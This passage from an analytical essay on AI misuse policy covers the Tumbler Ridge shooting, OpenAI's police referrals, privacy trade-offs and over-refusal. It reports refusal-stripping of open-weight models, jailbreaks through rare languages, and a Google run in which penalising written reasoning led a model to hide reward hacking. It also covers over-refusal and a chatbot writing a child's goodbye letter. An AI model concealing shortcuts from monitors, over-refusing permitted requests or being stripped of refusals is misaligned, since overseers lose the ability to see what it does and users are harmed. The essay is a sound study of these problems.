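Robustness doesn't depend on knowing who a user is or what they have done before, so it can stop a first-time offender. This matters if one answer could contribute to thousands of deaths. But the developer needs a fairly fixed definition of what to forbid, because it cannot block 99% of something it has not defined. Most people would agree on a definition for nerve gas, but harassment is harder to define because the same sentence may be a threat from one person and an ordinary message from another.

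"Speed-Running Content Moderation," an essay by a former Meta employee, argues that developers should put most of their effort into training models to respond as a qualified expert would in that context, and treat output filters as a last resort. This suggests that robustness doesn't require fixed rules. The writer now works for Forum AI, a company that evaluates models with experts' help, and so has an interest in this approach. The approach would probably handle the crime novelist better than a list of banned subjects.

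But the context usually comes from the user, and users can lie about it. As Brinsa puts it, the safeguard relies on a signal that the attacker writes. An account's past is harder to invent than a cover story, so a model with good judgement would benefit from the records that enforcement collects. A model with access to the man's earlier requests can recognise the sentence about Friday as a threat, but only because the company has kept a record of what he said about her.

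### After a download

With an open-weight model on his own computer, the man has no account to lose and can make as many attempts as he likes, though he may not need many. Stamos's slides describe a method that removes a model's ability to refuse. It takes minutes and requires no retraining. The slides count more than 5,200 models on Hugging Face that people have labelled as altered in this way. According to the slides, DeepSeek's R1, an open model from early 2025, complied with 94% of overtly malicious jailbreak requests, while comparable American models complied with 8%.

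Some people don't want to run a model themselves. Stamos found at least three vendors that sell uncensored models for $30 to $200 a month. These vendors take payments from customers, so the police or a payment company could still act against them, even though their models refuse nothing.

For everyone else, the remaining defences have to target what the person does with the text. A propagandist with a private model still needs accounts on a social network, where fake identities and coordinated posting are as visible as they were in the Philippines. A scammer still has to reach victims and collect their money. Kelley and colleagues list classifiers that look at accounts, and warnings in web browsers, among the usual defences against scams, and neither depends on which model wrote the message. Hacking is harder to stop, because free software now provides much of what an automated attack needs,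 and the people who run the target's computers have to do most of the defending.

None of this helps the woman much if the man sends the messages straight to her phone. She can block his number, and her phone company may have a record of where the messages came from, but by then she has read them.

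## What is lost when one view prevails

Large AI companies both train their models to refuse harmful requests and act against users who make them, so none follows one view completely, but a company can still lean too far toward one. If it relies mainly on a well-trained model, it may hire too few people to deal with users whom the training doesn't stop. A company that treats misuse mainly as forbidden text may refuse many harmless questions and still miss people who are planning harm. Cost, haste and gaps in the law can produce the same failures, so these views are not always to blame.

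### Tumbler Ridge

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five students and an educator at the local secondary school, according to Q107's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy*. She injured about 25 other people before killing herself. Ten days later, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police.

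She had described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days. An automated system flagged the conversations for staff, and about a dozen employees discussed whether to alert the Canadian police, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which draws on Wall Street Journal reporting. Some employees wanted to alert the police, but management decided against it (Radio Big Boy, 2026). OpenAI's rule was to contact the police only about a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others", and the company said it had seen no credible or imminent planning. It contacted the police after the attack.

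After the ban, she got around the systems meant to stop banned users from opening new accounts, and OpenAI discovered her second ChatGPT account only after the police had announced her name, according to CFJC Today's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026). The games platform Roblox also banned an account linked to her, which was allegedly used in a game that simulated a shooting, according to RED FM's *OpenAI banned Tumbler Ridge shooting suspect’s account prior to attack* (2026). It is unclear whether Roblox did so before the attack.

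OpenAI used a classifier, human reviewers and a usage policy to find the account and close it. The disputed decision was about when to call the police, and a social network could have made the same one, so the facts poorly fit the description of a company that trusted its model too much. Facebook's early test for a credible threat looked for details such as a time and a place. That test suits a public post by someone who wants to frighten a victim, but it suits a private chat much less well, because a person brooding about violence, with nobody to frighten, may never mention a date.

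OpenAI has since come to a similar view. Its *Our commitment to community safety* says that the company may now refer users to the police even if they do not discuss "the target, means, and timing" of an attack. Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice-president for global policy, said that the company would refer the June 2025 account to the police if it found the account today, according to the news article *Tumbler Ridge shooter had second ChatGPT account*.

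Nobody knows whether a referral would have saved anyone. The police already had some knowledge of the danger, because they had previously seized firearms from the attacker over concerns about her mental health, according to Gadget Review's *Did OpenAI Staff Know About Mass Shooter’s Plans?*. A warning from OpenAI might have made them act again, or they might have recorded it and done nothing. JURIST's *British Columbia chief coroner orders inquest into Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026) reports that the inquest will examine the role of AI, possible failures of state systems, the source of the weapons and the availability of mental health services in remote areas. Victims' families have filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI, and Sam Altman has publicly apologised, according to Particle News' *OpenAI faces new scrutiny over missed police alerts*.

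### Who reads the chats

A better threshold helps only if somebody reads the conversation in time. The Pulitzer Center investigated OpenAI's tiny review team, which had millions of ChatGPT messages to search. One member, called Sarah in the investigation, felt as if she read people's diaries for a living.

Some invented figures illustrate how many people the work might need. If one in 10,000 of 700 million weekly users writes something that a person ought to read, reviewers have 70,000 conversations to read each week. At five minutes each, that takes about 5,800 hours, or nearly 150 full-time reviewers, who would also need to cover dozens of languages. A company with thousands of employees could afford such a team, so cost alone would not explain a tiny one unless far more conversations needed reading than this example assumes.

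Reviewers also have to know what they are looking for. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times article based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, found that in early 2025 the company's investigators looked for fraud, influence operations and, because the law required it, child sexual abuse material. They did not yet look for users who might harm themselves.

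Social platforms had policed the same three things for years. A user in despair is not abusing anyone, so an investigator looking for offenders has no reason to open his conversations. This gap therefore came at least as much from the habits of trust and safety as from faith in the model. The law also contributed, since it required OpenAI to act on child abuse material but not to look for signs of suicide.

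Product decisions caused another delay. OpenAI's safety researchers had worked with the MIT Media Lab on a study of heavy users, which led to the idea of suggesting a break to people in very long sessions. According to the copy of the article on the MIT Media Lab's site, the researchers weren't sure how hard to push the product team, and some colleagues thought the study was too small and badly designed. The company took up the idea only months later, after reports that some users had suffered severely. The colleagues may have been right about the study, but a reminder to take a break is a minor change that does not need strong evidence.

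### What OpenAI announced in October

On October 30, 2026, OpenAI said that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of the year. It also announced new restrictions, which Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks*, describes:

- Users of any age will get less detail from ChatGPT about earlier mass attacks and the attackers, and it will not reconstruct an attack or explain how the attacker got the weapons.
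- For teenagers, it will withhold practical information about weapons and security systems, even if they show no sign of violent intent.
- It will be able to end a chat automatically if the user seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account for a time if this happens repeatedly.
- Parents with linked accounts already get an alert if OpenAI deactivates a teenager's account over violence, and the company is working on alerts for pauses.

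The figure of 200 is hard to interpret. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) points out that OpenAI did not break it down by place or outcome, or give a figure for an earlier quarter. Without an earlier figure, nobody outside the company can tell how much difference the looser threshold made. The figure also does not measure how well OpenAI detects threats in languages other than English. People have bypassed refusals by using languages that are rare in the training data, and a classifier might miss threats in those languages too.

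The announcement described a way to challenge only one kind of mistake. An adult whom OpenAI's age-estimation software classifies as a teenager can prove his age through an outside company, Persona. The announcement described no appeal for someone whose account OpenAI has paused, or whom it has reported to the police. OpenAI does sometimes reverse its decisions. In the California stalking case, according to the complaint, a reviewer restored the man's account within a day, which also shows that a successful appeal can be dangerous. That is a reason to decide appeals carefully, which again takes reviewers' time.

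Public reporting is late as well. OpenAI promised to publish a Community Safety Report in early 2027 and update it every six months. The first edition will cover the second half of 2026, so it will leave out the June 2025 ban and the months around the shooting. OpenAI was much quicker on child safety, publishing figures for January to June 2025 on its reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children.

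The law probably explains much of this difference. American companies have to report child sexual abuse material they find, but have no similar duty to report violent conversations, so OpenAI already had records of the former. Still, large platforms have long published transparency reports, and a company that thought of itself as a platform might have started counting sooner.

### The privacy case

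OpenAI said it did not call the police in 2025 because the conversations did not meet its threshold. As a second reason, the company told reporters that reporting people can cause "distress" to a young person and their family, and that doing it too often "can introduce unintended harm".

This is more than an excuse, because very few people who write about violence go on to commit it. Suppose, with invented figures again, that 100,000 users write about violence in one quarter and that 10 of them would attack someone. OpenAI could choose between a strict threshold and a loose one:

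| | Strict threshold | Loose threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Future attackers referred | 5 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Other people referred | 200 (about 0.2%) | 1,000 (about 1%) |
| Share of referrals that concern a future attacker | 2.4% | 0.9% |

The loose threshold catches four more attackers and sends the police to 800 more people who would have attacked nobody. Many people would accept that trade-off if each visit were short and polite, but they might reconsider if armed officers arrived at the home of a teenager in a mental health crisis, or if a crime novelist ended up in a police database. Better reviewers could catch more attackers while sending the police to fewer harmless people, but nobody knows how many of the 100,000 are dangerous, so no company can calculate the best threshold.

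OpenAI has been criticized from both sides. In August 2025, two months after it banned the attacker, the company disclosed in *Helping people when they need it most* that a small team read the conversations of users who seemed to be planning to hurt others and might call the police about an imminent threat. Al-Sibai reported for Futurism that many people were furious that the company was scanning their chats. Six months later, Canadian ministers were angry that it had not called the police about a chat it had scanned.

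OpenAI said in the same post that it did not refer people at risk of suicide to the police, because of "the uniquely private nature of ChatGPT interactions". A sound practical argument for this is that a person who expects a police visit may stop confiding in the chatbot, and then neither the model nor a reviewer can help them.

Privacy is a weaker explanation for the review team's small size, since OpenAI lets other people read chats for other purposes. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reported from leaked documents that people were reading ChatGPT users' prompts, some sensitive and personal, to improve the company's models. Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, added that Europe's top court ruled in 2025 that the company that collects the data must tell users.

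Reading conversations to improve the model is less risky for the user than a safety review, because it is not meant to lead to a ban or a police visit, but a stranger still reads what the user wrote in private. OpenAI apparently employed far more people to improve the model's answers than to find users in danger. One would expect that from a company that regards the model as its main safeguard, but also from any company that wants a better product, so the difference in staffing doesn't settle which motive mattered more.

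### When misuse becomes a list of forbidden text

OpenAI's October restrictions also show the opposite danger. The limits on information about past attacks apply "regardless of a user's age or reason for asking". Someone who wants to copy a school shooting gets less help, and so does a teacher preparing a lesson on gun violence or a lawyer acting for one of the Tumbler Ridge families. OpenAI withholds the details even if other websites publish them, so the restrictions may do little more than delay a determined copycat.

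The rule has a practical merit, because users can lie about their reasons and the rule applies whatever their reasons are. Dave Willner made the same choice at Facebook, with the same drawback, when he told moderators to look for orange hats instead of ugly clothes. The restriction on teenagers goes further, since it applies to a student who has shown no violent intent and only wants to know how a burglar alarm works.

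*SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*, a study of Google's Gemini models, measures over-refusal by counting how often a model refuses harmless prompts that look harmful. It also concludes that supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, is a good stage for changing such behaviour. If so, a team that can only edit the rules cannot fix over-refusal on its own. OpenAI published no figures on how many adults its software wrongly treats as teenagers, so outsiders can't estimate how many people get the restricted answers by mistake.

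Refusing too much can also weaken protection later, because users complain and the company relaxes its rules. In February 2025 OpenAI loosened its safeguards after complaints that ChatGPT would not discuss sex or violence in some contexts, and Altman wrote that he would like a "grown-up mode". *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people when they need it most"* reports that by August the company was publicly explaining its safeguards. These events don't establish whether the looser rules contributed to the death. But a company that swings between strict and loose rules has probably not found a good way to tell dangerous conversations from harmless ones.

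The complaint that safety is a polite word for censorship predates ChatGPT. In 2022, users made it about OpenAI's image generator, and American conservatives were making it about social platforms. Banning a fraud ring rarely provokes this complaint, but refusals often do, because many of the people a model turns away have done nothing wrong. Much of the problem comes from defining misuse by the text, since a company that does so has to turn away everyone who wants that text. Cost also contributes, because a word list is cheaper than a system that can judge context.

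Treating misuse as moderation also tends to produce rules after an incident has occurred. In *ChatGPT under scrutiny as Florida investigates campus shooting*, written for the security company Malwarebytes, Bradbury (2026) calls OpenAI's parental controls and revised threshold "reactions rather than safety-first preparations". Bradbury also asks why a banned user could simply open another account.

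Trust and safety teams have always learned from cases, as YouTube did from the video of the Egyptian protester, and there may be no other way to learn about a new kind of abuse. But school shootings were not new in 2025, and banned users have been returning for as long as online accounts have existed. The speed of OpenAI's growth is a better explanation for these omissions. According to the New York Times reporters, the company was unprepared to sell a consumer product to millions of people. It then hired thousands of staff in a hurry.

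### A penalty on the wrong text

An accident at Google raises a further doubt about policing text. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of trouble, such as plans for reward hacking (taking shortcuts to a good score). *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for such shortcuts to the written reasoning.

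Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives the details. Over the course of the run, the model's open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, judging by how often it used related words, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Google compared this with a similar run in which the training process no longer had access to the reasoning. In that run, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty was probably the reason it had stopped mentioning them. The run was small and was not part of any production model.

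Google gave the accident as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. It made no claim about content moderation, so reading the result as a limit on policing text in general is an inference. That inference is weak for the man who wants to frighten his former partner, because in his case the text is the harm. If training stops the model from writing threats in its answers, he doesn't get them, whatever the model writes in its reasoning.

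The inference is stronger when the text is only a sign of harm. The Tumbler Ridge attacker's chats injured nobody, but they were a warning. If ChatGPT ends every conversation in which someone dwells on violence, some users may learn to avoid the subject or move to another chatbot, and reviewers will then see fewer warning signs. People on social networks similarly misspelled slurs to get past filters. But Google's figures can't be used to estimate how many ChatGPT users would hide such signs, because people do so by choice, while a model changes through training.

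In a company whose two teams share a model, a trust and safety team that found alarming passages in the model's reasoning might reasonably ask the developers to train them away. Doing so could remove the evidence that alignment researchers need. Google's loss came from an engineering mistake, not from a view of misuse, but someone who thinks of every bad text as a violation would be more likely to cause the same loss on purpose.

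### Attempts to combine the two

OpenAI made one serious attempt to combine the two approaches in October 2025, when it retrained ChatGPT to respond better to users with signs of psychosis, mania, suicidal thoughts or unhealthy attachment to the chatbot. *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* describes how the company tracked the model's performance before and after release and estimated how common such conversations were in real use. The retraining came from alignment and the estimate of prevalence from trust and safety. OpenAI warned that these conversations are so rare that small differences in how it measures them can change the figures substantially.

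Platformer reported that, by OpenAI's count, undesired responses fell by 65% to 80% compared with August. That is a large improvement, but between a fifth and about a third of the earlier failures remained. OpenAI both defined the desired behaviour and measured it, so its figures have the weakness that Ravi Iyer found in Meta's. The MIT lab that had worked on the study of heavy users provided some support. It found the new model significantly better in conversations that simulated mental health crises, though not in every area.

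OpenAI later gave its model some of the history that investigators use, in the form of safety summaries that carry signs of risk from one conversation to another. A summary might be enough for a chatbot to recognise the man's message about Friday as a threat. In the company's internal tests, users had no meaningful preference between everyday answers written with and without summaries, so the feature does not seem to make ordinary conversations worse. OpenAI uses it for self-harm and harm to others, and may explore similar methods for biology and hacking. The company has to keep notes on people's worst moments, which some users will dislike.

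OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature is meant to address the privacy objection by getting the user's consent first. The user names a friend or relative. If software flags a possible risk of self-harm and a trained employee agrees, OpenAI sends the contact a short message that does not reveal what the user wrote. Web Sage Education's *When the Chat Window Watches Back*, published on an anonymous website, objects that this is still monitoring. It is, but the user has agreed to it and chosen who will be told. The feature also adds work for human reviewers, who were already too few.

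Google covers account enforcement, safeguards against misuse, and loss of control in a single report on Gemini 4 Argon. A shared report does not show that the teams behind it work together, and David Sullivan suspected that at many companies such teams do not.

The combined systems have done badly in outside tests. OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens with special safeguards in August 2026. In October, the watchdog group Common Sense Media found that most of those safeguards failed (Chatterjee, 2026, *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards*). The chatbot talked to teenagers like a friend, and parents got no alert when users discussed suicide or self-harm. The group recommended that nobody under 18 use ChatGPT.

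Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) blames failures like these on the lack of a legal duty. No American federal law specifically requires chatbot companies to test for harm to children, so most of their safeguards are promises they can withdraw. The group, which campaigns for regulation, wants Congress to require companies to run safety tests and publish the results. It also points out that teenagers may prefer chatbots with fewer safeguards, and that a careful company cannot prevent this on its own.

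In a second test, in November, a non-profit helping Oregon sue OpenAI judged 41% of ChatGPT's replies to simulated children harmful. The figure rose to 82% when its researchers used simple tricks to get round the safeguards (Newsroom America, *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds*, 2026). These rates depend on the group's own prompts and definition of harm, so they neither contradict OpenAI's figures on improvement nor show how often real children get such replies.

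The individual failures are harder to dismiss. ChatGPT wrote a "final goodbye" letter for a simulated 13-year-old. Better training should have prevented this. Alerts to parents were meant to help when training failed, but in almost every case no alert came.
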